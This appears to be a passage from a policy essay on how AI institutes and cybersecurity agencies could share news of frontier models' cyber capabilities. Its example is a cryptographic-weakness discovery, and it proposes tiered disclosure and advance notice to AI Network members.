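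AI institutes needed different information from the same discovery. They needed to know that models at two companies could find new weaknesses in deployed cryptography, but not which algorithm was broken. An institute that knew this could test other models on newly invented toy ciphers with a planted flaw, without access to the secret details. It could also estimate when the ability might spread. If open-weight models lag by the four to seven months that UK AISI measured for other cyber tasks, and October 2026 is roughly the right starting point, the first might manage something similar between February and May 2027. The lag for this kind of mathematics could be quite different, which is a good reason to start measuring it.

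AI institutes were the natural channel for the July incident because the remedy was to change how evaluators configure their tests, and few security agencies would have known which settings to change. But the institute had to contact GitHub and the affected people directly, and software maintainers elsewhere were more likely to listen to a cybersecurity agency than to an evaluation institute they had never heard of.

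AI institutes and cybersecurity agencies could share one record, much as the health service, NICE and the medicines regulator read the same company entry in UK PharmaScan. Each country would name one reader at its AI institute and one at its cybersecurity agency. For the cryptographic discovery, the agency's reader could receive tier 3 while the institute's reader received only a description of the new capability. In July, the institute's reader would have received the fuller version.

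This arrangement would matter most to the AI Network's six members outside Five Eyes. France and Japan, for instance, probably have their own contacts with American agencies, but no public account shows that any of the six heard about the weaknesses before 2 December. The agency that controls such a finding should have to send all ten members a short instruction at least a day before it warns the public. With even a day's notice, a ministry in Nairobi could have prepared an answer for its banks.
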